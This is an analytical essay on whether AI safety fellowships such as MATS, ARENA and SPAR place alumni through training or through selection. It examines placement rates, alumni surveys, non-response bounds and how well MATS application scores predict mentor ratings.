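# Selection and training in the careers of alignment fellowship alumni

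## What alignment fellowships do, and two explanations of a good alumni record

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. AI alignment, its technical core, is the study of how to build systems that pursue the goals their developers intend. An alignment fellowship is a programme of weeks or months in which admitted applicants learn or do AI safety research, usually with a mentor and a stipend. The organisers want their fellows to go on to careers in the field, and several publish the share who do. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a nonprofit, reports 75% for people who took part before 2026. LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) reports 90%.

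The programmes may turn people into AI safety researchers, or they may be good at spotting people who were about to become AI safety researchers anyway. These figures could reflect any mix of the two.

### The programmes

Some fellowships consist of supervised research. MATS fellows work full-time with one or more mentors for 10 to 12 weeks, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. About three quarters then continue on a funded extension of six to twelve months, and MATS (2026) estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. At LASR Labs, teams of three or four fellows have 13 weeks in London to choose a project and write one paper. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a four-month fellowship in which its researchers pitch project ideas and supervise the work. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025.

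ARENA is a five-week taught course, also in London, that begins with an optional refresher on neural networks. Participants then spend a week each on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and the evaluation of language models, and finish with a short project.

Other programmes fit around a job or a degree. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs people remotely with mentors for three-month projects, and offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Its mentees choose to work between 5 and 20 hours a week, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*. AI Safety Camp also runs online for three months, with teams working on projects that the organisers chose beforehand. Members work ten hours a week, according to an events listing, Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual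 Edition 2026)*.

The full-time programmes reject nearly all applicants. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 2,203 applicants and 126 offers (5.7%), with another 63 people on the waiting list. ARENA had 571 applications for its course of May and June 2026. It reports 30 offers in one place and 35 people selected in another, so the rate was 5 or 6%. LASR Labs and Anthropic give no applicant counts in their calls for applications.

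SPAR has been easier to enter. According to its *Advice for applying*, in autumn 2025 it accepted 13% of those who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Entry may be getting harder. Kairos, which runs SPAR, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to take well over 500 mentees. If each application came from a different person, the acceptance rate would be a little better than one in twelve.

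### Two effects inside one placement rate

A person's career could go one way with a fellowship and another way without it, but only one of these happens. Statisticians describe both possibilities with potential outcomes, measured here on a fixed date, say two years after the programme. For each person, Y1 is 1 if they would be working in AI safety on that date after taking part, and 0 if not. Y0 is 1 if the same person would be working in AI safety on that date without having taken part, and 0 if not. An observer sees Y1 for fellows and Y0 for everyone else. The unseen value is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to a fellow without the programme or to a non-fellow with it.

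The letter E stands for the average over a group, and the vertical bar reads "among". So E[Y1 | admitted] is the share of admitted people who work in AI safety after the programme, which is the placement rate that a fellowship can publish (assume for simplicity that everyone admitted takes part). E[Y0 | not admitted] is the share of people outside the programme who work in AI safety. The gap between fellows and non-fellows is

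E[Y1 | admitted] − E[Y0 | not admitted].

Now subtract E[Y0 | admitted], the share of the admitted who would have ended up in AI safety without the programme, and add it straight back. The total stays the same, and the terms regroup:

gap = E[Y1 − Y0 | admitted] + (E[Y0 | admitted] − E[Y0 | not admitted]).

The term before the plus sign is the training effect, the average difference the programme makes to the later careers of the people it admitted, compared with what they would have done without it. The term in round brackets is the selection effect, the part of the gap that would exist even if the programme had never run, because of who applied and who got in. The training effect might be larger or smaller for the people the programme turned away.

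Suppose, for example, that a programme admits 100 fellows and 80 of them work in AI safety two years later, but 60 would have done so anyway. The training effect is then 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points. If 35 of every 100 rejected applicants work in AI safety on the same date, the raw gap between the two groups is 80 − 35 = 45 points, of which 60 − 35 = 25 come from selection. Someone who credited the programme with the whole gap would estimate its effect at more than twice its true size.

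The 20 points are also a net figure. The programme may have brought in 20 people and put nobody off, or it may have brought in 25 and lost five who would otherwise have joined the field but discovered during the fellowship that they disliked research.

In practice, nobody knows how many fellows would have entered the field without the programme, so we can infer very little about the effect of training from an 80% placement rate. If none of the fellows would have entered otherwise, the effect is +80 percentage points. If all 100 would have, it is −20, because the programme deterred or delayed 20 people who were on their way in. The effect could also be anywhere between these values. With a 90% placement rate, the range would be just as wide, from −10 to +90.

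Knowledge of particular people narrows the range. ARENA reports that six of the 26 people who finished its 2026 course had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up at the end, and that all six had their offers before the course began. Unless an offer fell through, Y0 is 1 for those six. At least 23% of the group would therefore have entered the field without ARENA, so its training effect is at most 77 points. Without the timing of the offers, a reader could easily have credited the course with all six jobs. The small number of jobs isn't evidence against the course, since many of the others were still applying on its last day, and five weeks is too soon to count placements.

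Kairos has tried to work out what a larger group would have done without its programmes. It identified around 80 people who took full-time roles at AI safety organisations after taking part, and it attributes a large share of these moves mainly to its own work, partly because many of the 80 had come across no other programme beforehand. It concedes that it is harder to be sure what they would have done otherwise. The lack of contact with other programmes is some evidence for its claim, but a person who found SPAR first might have found ARENA a few months later.

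That possibility complicates the meaning of Y0, because "without the programme" seldom means "without any programme". LASR Labs names MATS and three other fellowships as similar options, and eight of ARENA's 26 participants came to it from AI safety work or another fellowship. Without MATS, a MATS fellow may have gone to LASR Labs. Each fellowship could then have a small training effect on its own while all of them together have a large one, because closing one would send its fellows to the others, and closing all of them would leave the fellows without a fellowship. A funder deciding on one grant needs to know the effect of that fellowship alone, while someone asking whether fellowships as a whole have built the field needs to know their combined effect.

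### Who applies, and whom the programme picks

Selection happens in two stages. People decide whether to apply (self-selection), and then the programme decides whom to take (admission).

ARENA shapes its applicant pool before anyone applies. It advertises in fairly narrow channels, including its own mailing list and the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, to reach people who already know something about AI safety. Persistence also filters applicants. In the summer 2026 round at MATS, 569 of about 2,200 applicants had applied in an earlier round, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Someone who reapplies after a rejection probably hasn't given up on the field, and may well enter it by another route. SPAR's acceptance rates suggest a similar effect. Someone who applies to eight projects has more chances than someone who applies to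 one, so keen applicants get in more often even if every mentor ignores keenness.

The programmes then choose from whoever is left. MATS organisers narrow the pool using scores that a language model assigns against a rubric, and mentors rank the applicants they would like to supervise. Mentors choose the participants at SPAR, and project leads choose them at AI Safety Camp. ARENA selects on technical aptitude and on how likely an applicant is to pursue AI safety instead of general AI development. The second criterion is close to the outcome by which outsiders judge the course, so an organiser who applied it perfectly would have an excellent placement rate even if the course taught nothing.

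The formula can be split the same way. In the earlier example, suppose that 5 in 100 people with similar degrees who never applied work in AI safety. The fellows' lead over this group is 80 − 5 = 75 points, made up of 20 from the training effect, 25 from admission (60 − 35) and 30 from self-selection (35 − 5). Comparing fellows with rejected applicants removes the 30 points of self-selection but not the 25 of admission. Comparing them with near misses, the applicants who scored close to the admission threshold but were rejected or waitlisted, should remove most of the 25 as well, so study designs for these programmes tend to start from near misses.

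Some evidence bears on which stage matters more, but it concerns the quality of fellows' work, not their careers. MATS (2026) found that mentors' ratings of fellows stayed nearly the same across four cohorts while the admissions process changed, and concluded that the applicant pool limits quality more than the scoring does. The ratings may also have stayed steady because mentors grade each cohort against what they have come to expect.

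The applicants most likely to have AI safety careers can be the ones a fellowship helps least. Imagine one applicant with a 95% chance of an AI safety career after the fellowship and a 90% chance without it, and another whose chances are 60% and 20%. Admitting the first gives the programme a better expected alumni record, but admitting the second makes more difference, because the fellowship raises that applicant's chance by 40 percentage points instead of five. MATS says it welcomes talented people whom traditional pipelines may overlook, and LASR Labs has taken chemists and physicists who had never worked on AI safety. If a programme strongly favoured the applicants with the most to gain, the selection effect could become negative, meaning that its fellows would have been less likely than rejected applicants to have AI safety careers without the fellowship.

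MATS selects fellows again partway through the program. Fellows apply for the extension, and the decision depends on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their work so far. Alumni who stayed a year have had more training than those who left after 12 weeks, but they had also impressed more people by week 12, so comparing the two groups has the same problem on a smaller scale.

### Skill, credential, contacts and speed

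The term "training effect" is slightly misleading, because it covers everything a programme changes about its fellows' careers, and teaching is only part of that.

The obvious way a fellowship helps is by teaching skills. A fellow learns to run experiments, or to tell a promising question from a dull one, and is better at the work afterwards. The credential effect is the help a fellow gets because admission is a signal to employers, apart from any skill gained. When a programme offers places to one applicant in eighteen, an employer can learn something from the offer before the fellow has started. LASR Labs advertises both benefits when it promises a published result and "evidence that you can do research". ARENA's six early job offers show how the credential could help before the training does. ARENA told applicants of its decisions on 15 April, and the course started on 25 May. An employer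 who made a job offer between those dates could have been swayed by the admission before the candidate had attended any classes. If that happened, Y0 was not certain to be 1 for all six, and the floor of 23% is a little less certain than it looks.

Contacts matter too. MATS fellows share an office, meals and housing for 12 weeks. At the end of ARENA's course, another six participants were in hiring processes, two of which came about directly because the participants had spent five weeks in a building full of AI safety organisations. Anthropic's fellows have mentors who work at the company, and over 35% of past fellows later joined it full-time. Skill, credential and contact are hard to separate there, since four months of supervised work teaches fellows and also lets the company see how they work.

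A programme can also accelerate careers, meaning that fellows reach the same career sooner than they would have without it. In its call for summer 2026, MATS said it had "accelerated 446 fellows". Acceleration makes the measured training effect depend on the date of the follow-up. Suppose 12 of the 20 extra people in the example would have got into AI safety by themselves a year later. A survey at two years would measure an effect of 20 points and a survey at three years would measure eight, and both would be correct. A year of a good researcher's time is valuable, especially to anyone who thinks the next few years decide how AI turns out, but it is a different benefit from permanently adding a researcher to the field.

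It is also easy to credit a fellowship wrongly for how quickly its fellows start having an impact. Kairos once estimated that its most promising participants needed one to three years to do so, and now estimates five to nine months. It attributes the change mostly to a stronger sense of urgency among participants. An organiser who compared this year's fellows with those of a few years ago would see that they had an impact much sooner, but much of that speedup would also have occurred among people who never applied.

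### Displacement

Displacement occurs when a fellow takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled. In the example, the programme moved 20 more people into AI safety than would have entered it otherwise. If 15 of them displaced equally good candidates who then left the field, AI safety gained five people. If the displaced candidates found other jobs in the field, it gained more. The credential effect is especially prone to displacement, because a credential that gets a fellow hired over an equally able stranger doesn't get the employer a better researcher. It may still save the employer time on the search.

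The amount of displacement depends on whether good candidates or open posts are scarcer, and the programmes disagree about where the bottleneck is. MATS calls reducing risks from unaligned AI one of the world's most "talent-constrained" problems, which would make displacement rare. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the biggest gap had moved from researchers to generalists, the people who run projects and organisations. If Kairos is right, graduates of research fellowships compete with each other for posts more than they used to, and the same placement rate adds fewer people to the field. Founders are a partial exception because they create posts instead of filling them, though a new organisation may still compete with older ones for grants. MATS says around 10% of its alumni have co-founded an AI safety organisation or research team.

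## MATS: what its alumni surveys and placement figures show

MATS has published two placement rates for different sets of alumni, both in the calls for applications it posts before each cohort. In the call with a deadline of 2 October 2025, it reported that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field that were still active. It repeated both figures for the same alumni in the call with a deadline of 7 June 2026. In the next call, with a deadline of 6 September 2026, it reported that 75% of alumni who had graduated before 2026 were working on AI safety or security.

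MATS sometimes omits the graduation cut-off for its 80% figure. In December 2025, MATS (2025) told a mailing list that the figure covered people who had graduated before 2025. In a public forum post advertising the same January deadline, MATS wrote that about 80% of alumni worked in the field, without giving a cut-off. A reader of the post would think the figure included the latest fellows, who had barely had time to look for work.

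### How many people the percentages cover

None of these calls gives the size of the group behind the percentage or the method MATS used to find out where people work, but its other figures put limits on the size. MATS counted more than 200 of the pre-2025 alumni in the field, at employers such as Anthropic, RAND and the UK's AI Security Institute. If they make up 80% of the group, it had at least 250 members. MATS had 446 fellows in total by January 2026, and 98 of them seem to have been in the summer 2025 cohort, which leaves at most 348. The 80% therefore describes between 250 and 348 people, and the 10% describes 25 to 35 founders.

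The same arithmetic gives a rough placement rate for the 2025 graduates, assuming the rate for earlier alumni was still 80% when MATS calculated the 75%. If there were 348 earlier alumni, then 0.75 × 446 − 0.80 × 348 leaves about 56 of the 98 newer graduates in the field, or 57%. If there were only 250, the newer group has 196 people and its rate is 69%. Both estimates are sensitive to rounding. If MATS rounds to the nearest five points, the newer and older graduates could have almost the same rate.

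A lower rate for 2025 graduates wouldn't mean that the programme had got worse, because they have had less time to find a job and some have gone back to finish degrees. Most fellows also stay on for the extension, so someone from the summer 2025 cohort could still have been on a MATS stipend in the summer of 2026. MATS doesn't say whether it counts them as working in AI safety, as a graduate, or as neither.

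It doesn't define "working in AI safety or security" either. The hard cases are at the large AI companies, where alumni may work on making models safe or on making them more powerful. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, said in 2024 that 3.7% of surveyed alumni described themselves as working on AI capabilities, the second kind of work. That suggests the problem is small, at least among respondents and by their own description of their jobs.

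For the founders' figure, most of the calls refer to active start-ups, but MATS has also used the broader phrase "organizations or research teams". A new team inside an existing company or university may be valuable, but it's less clear that it adds jobs to the field, because its budget might otherwise have paid for other safety researchers.

### The 2025 alumni survey

MATS also surveys its alumni about things that an outsider couldn't find on a LinkedIn profile. The latest survey with published results went out in the third quarter of 2025 and drew 123 responses. An unsigned analysis by MATS breaks down 106 of them by the respondent's latest cohort. The table below converts the percentages in that analysis into numbers of people. A frontier lab, in the last column, is a company that builds the most capable AI models.

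| Cohort | Respondents | Any publication since MATS | Paper at a top conference | Funding since MATS | At an AI safety organisation | At a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 5.0 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 5.1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6.0 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 10 |
| 6.1 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| 7.0 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| 7.1 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 14 |
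| 8.0 | 15 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 13 |
| 8.1 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 17 | 18 |
| All | 106 | 68 | 35 | 49 | 101 | 86 |

The two employer columns deserve little weight. Across all cohorts, 101 of the 106 respondents (95%) are listed at an AI safety organisation and 86 (81%) at a frontier lab, so most people must be in both columns. But the MATS commentary gives the share at AI safety non-profits and companies as "50–80%+", while the share in every cohort is at least 83%. MATS may have meant a narrower category. All 18 respondents from cohort 8.1 are also listed at frontier labs, which is hard to believe.

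The timing of the answers is a bigger problem. Cohort 10.0 took place in summer 2026 and MATS runs its cohorts in order, so 8.0 took place in summer 2025. The rows ending in .1 presumably cover people who stayed for an extension. So the 33 people in the last two rows answered during the fellowship or within weeks of it, and 32 of them were "at an AI safety organisation". For many of them, that may have been where they were doing the fellowship.

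Of the 73 respondents from cohorts up to 7.1, 56 (77%) had published something since MATS, compared with 12 of the 33 (36%) from the latest two rows. The difference mostly reflects how much time each group has had to publish, since papers take months to write and more months to get through review.

The fall in funding is steeper. About three quarters of respondents up to cohort 6.1 had received funding after MATS (33 of 43), compared with a quarter of later respondents (16 of 63). The change may have little to do with the quality of the fellows. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS considered whether fellows had won outside money when deciding who could stay for the extension, so fellows had a strong reason to apply for grants. MATS now pays for the extension itself. The analyst also counted every blank answer as "no funding".

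The survey asked alumni how MATS had helped them. Of the respondents, 32 named increased research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor, 13 one-to-one support from MATS staff and six something else. MATS writes that connections and the résumé "dominate the list" and that alumni name skill less often than networks and credentials. Skill was the most common single answer, so that's wrong if each answer is counted separately. It's true if the résumé, connections and references are added together, which gives 75 mentions against 32 for skill, though some people probably ticked more than one.

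It matters whether MATS helps its alumni through the credential or through new skills, because the credential effect is more prone to displacement. Alumni report a good deal of both, but they aren't well placed to separate the two. They usually have to guess how much having MATS on their résumé mattered, which the hiring manager knows.

Other self-reports suggest that fellows feel they learn something. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, scholars (as MATS then called its fellows) rated their improvement on ten-point scales at an average of 1.5 points for technical depth, 1.9 for breadth of knowledge and 1.35 for research taste, the judgement to choose good questions. MATS also asked them before and after the programme how many professionals in the field they could approach for advice, and the median scholar's answer rose by five. The gain in contacts is a little more trustworthy than the gain in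 skill, since people can count contacts, but both figures lack a comparison group. Someone who spent the same ten weeks doing research in Berkeley without MATS would also have learned things and met people.

### What the missing answers can hide

MATS gives no response rate for the 2025 survey. It had about 450 alumni at the time, so if it sent the survey to all of them, roughly 27% replied. Its 2024 alumni survey had a higher response rate, 46%. In that survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, a figure Kidd still quoted in 2026.

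The 78% describes the people who replied, and it's possible to work out how far the figure for all alumni could be from it. Call the response rate r, the share of respondents who gave a certain answer p, and the unknown share of non-respondents who would have given the same answer q. The true share among all alumni is then

pr + q(1 − r).

The survey measures p and r but not q, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting q to 0 gives the lowest possible value of the true share, pr, and setting it to 1 gives the highest, pr + (1 − r). With r = 0.46 and p = 0.78, the true share lies between 0.36 and 0.90. The width of this range is 1 − r, or 54 points here, and doesn't depend on p, so the only way to narrow it without making assumptions is to get more people to answer.

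This calculation assumes that the 78% covers everyone who replied. If MATS asked only alumni who had published something, as the question's wording suggests, then the 78% and p apply only to that group.

The extremes are implausible because they require all non-respondents to give the same answer, and people ignore surveys for mundane reasons. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to credit MATS with a publication, q, the share of them who would do so, would be 0.39 and the overall figure would be 57%. This value of q is my assumption, and a different value would change the overall figure.

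The bounds are even wider for a single cohort. MATS had 63 scholars in the winter of 2023–24, and the 2025 table has ten respondents from that cohort (rows 5.0 and 5.1), nine of them at an AI safety organisation. The true share would be 14% (9 of 63) if the other 53 had all left the field, and 98% (62 of 63) if they were all still in it. A few of the 53 may appear in later rows because they came back for another cohort, but that would hardly change the range.

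Alumni who answer the MATS survey probably do better than those who don't. MATS writes that its survey leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni, and advises treating the results as an upper bound on its impact. The placement figures also suggest a bias. If 95% of the 123 respondents and 75% of all pre-2026 alumni were in the field, then only about two thirds of non-respondents would have been. This is a rough estimate of the bias because the two percentages use different definitions and dates.

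"Upper bound" is slightly too strong, however. Non-response almost certainly biases the results in the programme's favour, but alumni can also underrate what it did for them. For example, an alumnus may never find out that they got an interview because a recruiter recognised the name MATS.

### Asking alumni what would have happened otherwise

Even if every alumnus had answered, the 78% would be hard to interpret because it combines "possibly" with "probably". Someone who thinks there was a one in four chance that their paper would never have existed without MATS can honestly choose "possibly". If every such answer meant a one in four chance, alumni would in effect be crediting MATS with about 20% of the papers (0.78 × 0.25). If they all meant a three in four chance, the figure would be 58%. MATS has separate counts for the two answers, so it could easily clear this up.

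The question is also about a particular publication. Almost any paper depends on who happened to work together, and a fellow who hadn't written this one with this mentor might have written a different one with somebody else. In that case, the paper wouldn't exist without MATS, but the fellow would have published just as much without the program.

Some alumni reported that MATS had brought a publication forward, 10% by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. These figures and the 78% add up to 102%, so either the answers overlap or the percentages have different denominators.

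Gratitude and hindsight also bias the answers in favour of MATS. Fellows rated a recent cohort 9.4 out of 10 on average, with a median of 10, and people who liked a programme that much, and whose mentors may still be writing their references, aren't neutral judges of it. An alumnus with a job in the field can trace how MATS led to it, but can't know where a different decision that spring would have led.

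One set of answers avoids hindsight, because MATS collected it before the fellows had any results. At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme it asked scholars what they would most likely have been doing that winter if MATS didn't exist. The most common answers were:

- independent alignment research without a mentor (24%)
- a job at a technology company outside alignment (21%)
- independent alignment research with a mentor (13%)
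- taking classes (13%)

If each person gave one answer, 37% expected to be doing alignment research even without MATS. If people could give several answers, the share could be as low as 24%. MATS's descriptions of the question conflict on which was allowed. One scholar named the Astra Fellowship, another research programme in Berkeley, as the alternative, which is another example of the problem of substitutes.

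These answers describe only one winter. Someone who would have spent it at a software company might have moved into AI safety a year later, and someone who would have done research alone, with no mentor and no income from it, might have given up by the summer. For at least a quarter of the cohort, the programme can't have been what first got them to work on alignment, but it could have improved their conditions by giving them a mentor, a stipend and colleagues. It could have had a larger effect on the fifth who would have been at a technology company.

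Surveys about the stipend also suggest that MATS fellows were motivated. When MATS surveyed alumni after its summer 2023 programme, 35% said they would have come for no stipend, and 30% said so in the 2024 survey. This may be a sign of selection, since people who would do alignment research unpaid are the most likely to have found a way into the field without help. But the evidence is limited, because MATS also provided housing, food and an office, and some of those alumni explained that they had savings or a job to return to. Others might have been willing to come unpaid because they expected the programme to change their careers a great deal. Willingness to come unpaid shows that fellows valued MATS highly, which could be because it gave them an enormous boost or because they were already set on the field and enjoyed the work.

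### The founders' testimony

The strongest claims for MATS come from alumni who later founded organisations. Marius Hobbhahn is the chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. MATS quotes him as saying that "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." Jesse Hoogland directs Timaeus, which studies how a model's internal structure develops during training. He thought something like its research agenda would probably have come into existence anyway, but that MATS had brought it forward by more than a year.

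I trust these founders' statements more than a ticked box on a survey. Founders know where they met their co-founders and what they were planning to do before that, and Hoogland was willing to say that his work would probably have happened regardless. But MATS chose which founders to quote, founders for whom the fellowship made no difference have little reason to write a testimonial, and Hobbhahn has also been a MATS mentor.

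The testimony also concerns whether an organisation would exist without MATS, while the placement rate concerns whether fellows work in AI safety. Hobbhahn may be right that there would be no Apollo without MATS, but he might still have had a career in AI safety at another organisation, so his own Y0 could be 1 while Apollo's is 0. The effect of MATS would then show up in the careers of the people Apollo hired, some of whom never attended MATS, and a survey of MATS alumni would miss it. A programme that produced a few such organisations could be worth its cost even if its training had almost no effect on the average fellow. With 25 to 35 founders and a handful of public statements, we can't tell how many of the organisations are like Apollo and how many are like Timaeus.

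### Speed as the aim

In 2026, Kidd replied to critics of these figures that they were measuring MATS against the wrong goal. He said its main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and it doesn't need to be the sole cause of a hire. That is why it picks the strongest applicants and gives them a mentor, computing power and support staff. He added that many alumni wouldn't have been hired without MATS, and named one at Anthropic.

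He also argued that the fellows must be gaining something. MATS pays less and carries less prestige than a full-time post at an established safety organisation, so the best applicants would presumably take such a post if they could get one straight away. Since they come to MATS, they must not have had a better offer.

A fellow who accepts a place has judged it better than the alternatives, and this evidence doesn't depend on survey answers. It doesn't show how much better, though. The next best option may have been another fellowship, or a job offer that would have arrived two months later. Some people also choose training when they already have a job offer, as did the six ARENA participants who had offers in AI safety before taking the course.

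If MATS aims to speed up entry into the field, the placement rate is a poor way to judge it, because starting sooner doesn't raise the share of alumni who eventually work in the field. If 100 fellows each started useful work six months sooner, the field would gain 50 researcher-years, all of them early. If the programme brought in 20 people who would never have come otherwise, and each stayed for five years, the field would gain 100 researcher-years over a longer period. Someone who expects AI to be transformed within two or three years might prefer the earlier gain. Kidd thinks time is that short, and gives this as one reason for not choosing fellows at random.

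A fellow who is ready six months earlier may take a job that another good candidate would have had, so the case for speeding up careers rests on the same disputed claim about scarce talent as the case for adding people.

So far, MATS's published evidence of speed is about papers: the 10% who saved more than six months, the 14% who saved between one and six, and Hoogland's estimate for his research agenda. Kidd's argument depends on how long fellows take to reach their first job in the field, compared with similar people who didn't attend. Kidd said in 2026 that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis. Dates of first jobs would be more useful in it than another placement rate.

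## MATS: how well application scores predict performance

MATS scores applications to its programme. In 2026 it compared the scores of the people it had admitted with what their mentors later thought of them. The results are in 31 short reports, grouped into four parts (A to D) and dated 10 May 2026, with no named author. Their purpose was to help design admissions for autumn 2026, not to measure the effect of the programme.

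MATS application scores predict performance poorly. If they predicted it closely, a good alumni record might mostly reflect good selection. But poor prediction doesn't imply that selection matters little and that training must explain the rest.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. A language model screened out the weakest and scored the rest against a rubric, and about 600 reached the last stage. These applicants then chose particular mentors or groups of mentors, which MATS calls streams, and each stream ranked the applicants it wanted. About 120 people received offers and about 63 more went on the waiting list.

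Three quarters of the applicants wanted to do empirical research, which mostly means running experiments on AI models. For them the rubric produced a composite score:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

Machine-learning engineering makes up half of the technical execution score, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. The rubric multiplies the research skills score by 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to their chosen streams, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. An excellent researcher from a distant field can therefore lose a fifth of the maximum score.

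### Predicting whom mentors choose

MATS first checked whether the composite score predicts who gets ranked by at least one stream. Across all tracks, streams ranked 189 people, roughly as many as received an offer or a place on the waiting list.

The usual measure for this kind of prediction is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one, with ties counting as half. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. For example, if two ranked applicants scored 3.0 and 2.4 and three unranked ones scored 2.8, 2.2 and 1.9, the ranked applicant has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

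MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for how well the score predicted whether streams ranked an applicant, among all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track. But MATS had used the score to decide who reached the last stage, and streams ranked none of the 892 people who didn't reach it, so much of the 0.82 comes from MATS's own use of the score. Among the 791 people in the last stage, the AUC was 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.72). MATS had let some of them through by other routes. Mentors tended to prefer applicants with higher scores, but when a ranked applicant was paired with an unranked one, the unranked applicant had the higher score about a third of the time.

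Within the last stage, the relationship between score and being ranked by a stream is uneven. MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides 575 applicants into ten groups by score. Streams ranked 38% of the top group, 19% of the bottom group, and 7%, 30%, 2% and 28% of the next four groups up from the bottom. The document nevertheless concludes that people in the bottom groups essentially never get ranked, and suggests rejecting everyone below the 30th or 40th percentile. But streams ranked 33 of the 235 people in the bottom four groups (14%), so the rule would have rejected some people MATS's mentors wanted.

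Strong scores on other measures can make up for a low composite. MATS's *D1 — Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* compares two groups of last-stage applicants. The first group scored below the median on the composite but above the median on at least two other measures, such as a coding test or a test of research taste. The second scored above the median on the composite and on at most one other measure. Streams ranked 18.2% of the first group and 16.5% of the second.

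MATS also advanced 14 people to the last stage because of their coding test scores, although their composite scores were too low. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that streams ranked five of them (36%), compared with 19% of everyone in that stage. Another 118 reached that stage because a language model had recommended them for particular streams, and 13 (11%) were successful. Fourteen people are too few to show that the coding route was better, but the cutoff clearly excluded some applicants whom mentors would have wanted.

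### Predicting how fellows perform

A score that predicts which applicants mentors will choose does not necessarily predict performance, because mentors also make their choices before the programme. To test either judgement, MATS needs to know how fellows did afterwards. It mainly uses mentors' ratings of fellows' domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The summer 2026 cohort had no ratings yet in May, so nobody could test the composite score against them. The evidence comes from earlier cohorts, which MATS chose by other methods.

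Three of these cohorts (7.0, 8.0 and 9.0) took the same commercial coding test, made by CodeSignal. The table below combines results for all three from MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* with the share of the variation in ratings that the application data explained and the average rating out of ten. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that high scores go with high ratings no more often than with low ones.

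| Cohort | Coding test and admission (AUC) | Coding test and mentors' ratings (correlation) | Variance in ratings explained by the application | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | – | – | – | 7.20 |
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% | 7.34 |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% | 7.16 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 26% | 7.52 |

Coding test scores predicted who got in but had no visible relationship with how mentors later rated them. Each of the three correlations with mentor ratings is based on only 57 to 71 fellows, and their average, weighted by the number of fellows, is −0.09 (margin of error about ±0.14). The analyst recommended that MATS drop the test or give it less weight. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that in summer 2026, when MATS used its own coding test, the AUC for being ranked in the last stage was only 0.61.

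The fourth column comes from MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* For each cohort, the analyst fitted a formula to predict mentors' ratings from coding scores, education, counts of skills at three levels and, for the later two cohorts, reviewers' scores. The share of variance explained is how much of the variation in fellows' ratings the formula could reproduce.

These percentages are probably too high, because the analyst tested each formula on the same fellows used to fit it. If the analyst entered the three skill counts separately, the formula had five inputs for cohort 7.0 and nine for the others. With so few fellows, that many random inputs would, on average, explain 9%, 14% and 17% of the variance. The standard correction leaves roughly nothing for cohort 7.0, 24% for 8.0 and 12% for 9.0. The analyst summarised the results as under 25%, which is wrong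 for the raw figures but about right for the corrected ones. The analyst concluded that "fine-grained ranking within the top quintile is largely guesswork."

Human reviewers' scores may predict performance better than simple automated measures do. In MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, four scores from reviewers explained 16% and 18% of the variance in two cohorts, while a language model's counts of applicants' skills explained 5% and 6%. These counts don't fairly represent the summer 2026 rubric, which does much more than count skills.

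Only one test has compared the composite score with an outside measure. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a MATS stream that gives applicants a five-hour research-engineering task, designed independently of the MATS rubric. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between composite score and task result among the 87 people who completed the task, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.26. This result is hard to interpret because these people had already passed several rounds of selection, as explained below.

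### How good the ratings are

Application scores could also predict performance poorly because the mentor ratings used to measure it are flawed. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single factor accounts for 60 to 69% of the variation in mentors' ratings of four qualities. Mentors who thought highly of a fellow's research skill, for example, also tended to think highly of their commitment to the mission. The analyst calls this a halo effect, where a good general impression raises every score. Some fellows may also be good at everything, which would produce the same pattern.

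MATS also measures performance by having reviewers score a research plan that each fellow writes during the programme. In MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the correlations between plan scores and mentors' ratings in the three cohorts were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. Plan scores also had almost no relationship with whether fellows published afterwards. At least one of these measures must be poor, or they measure very different things. If only half the variation in mentors' ratings reflected fellows' ability, even an application process that judged ability perfectly could explain at most half the variation.

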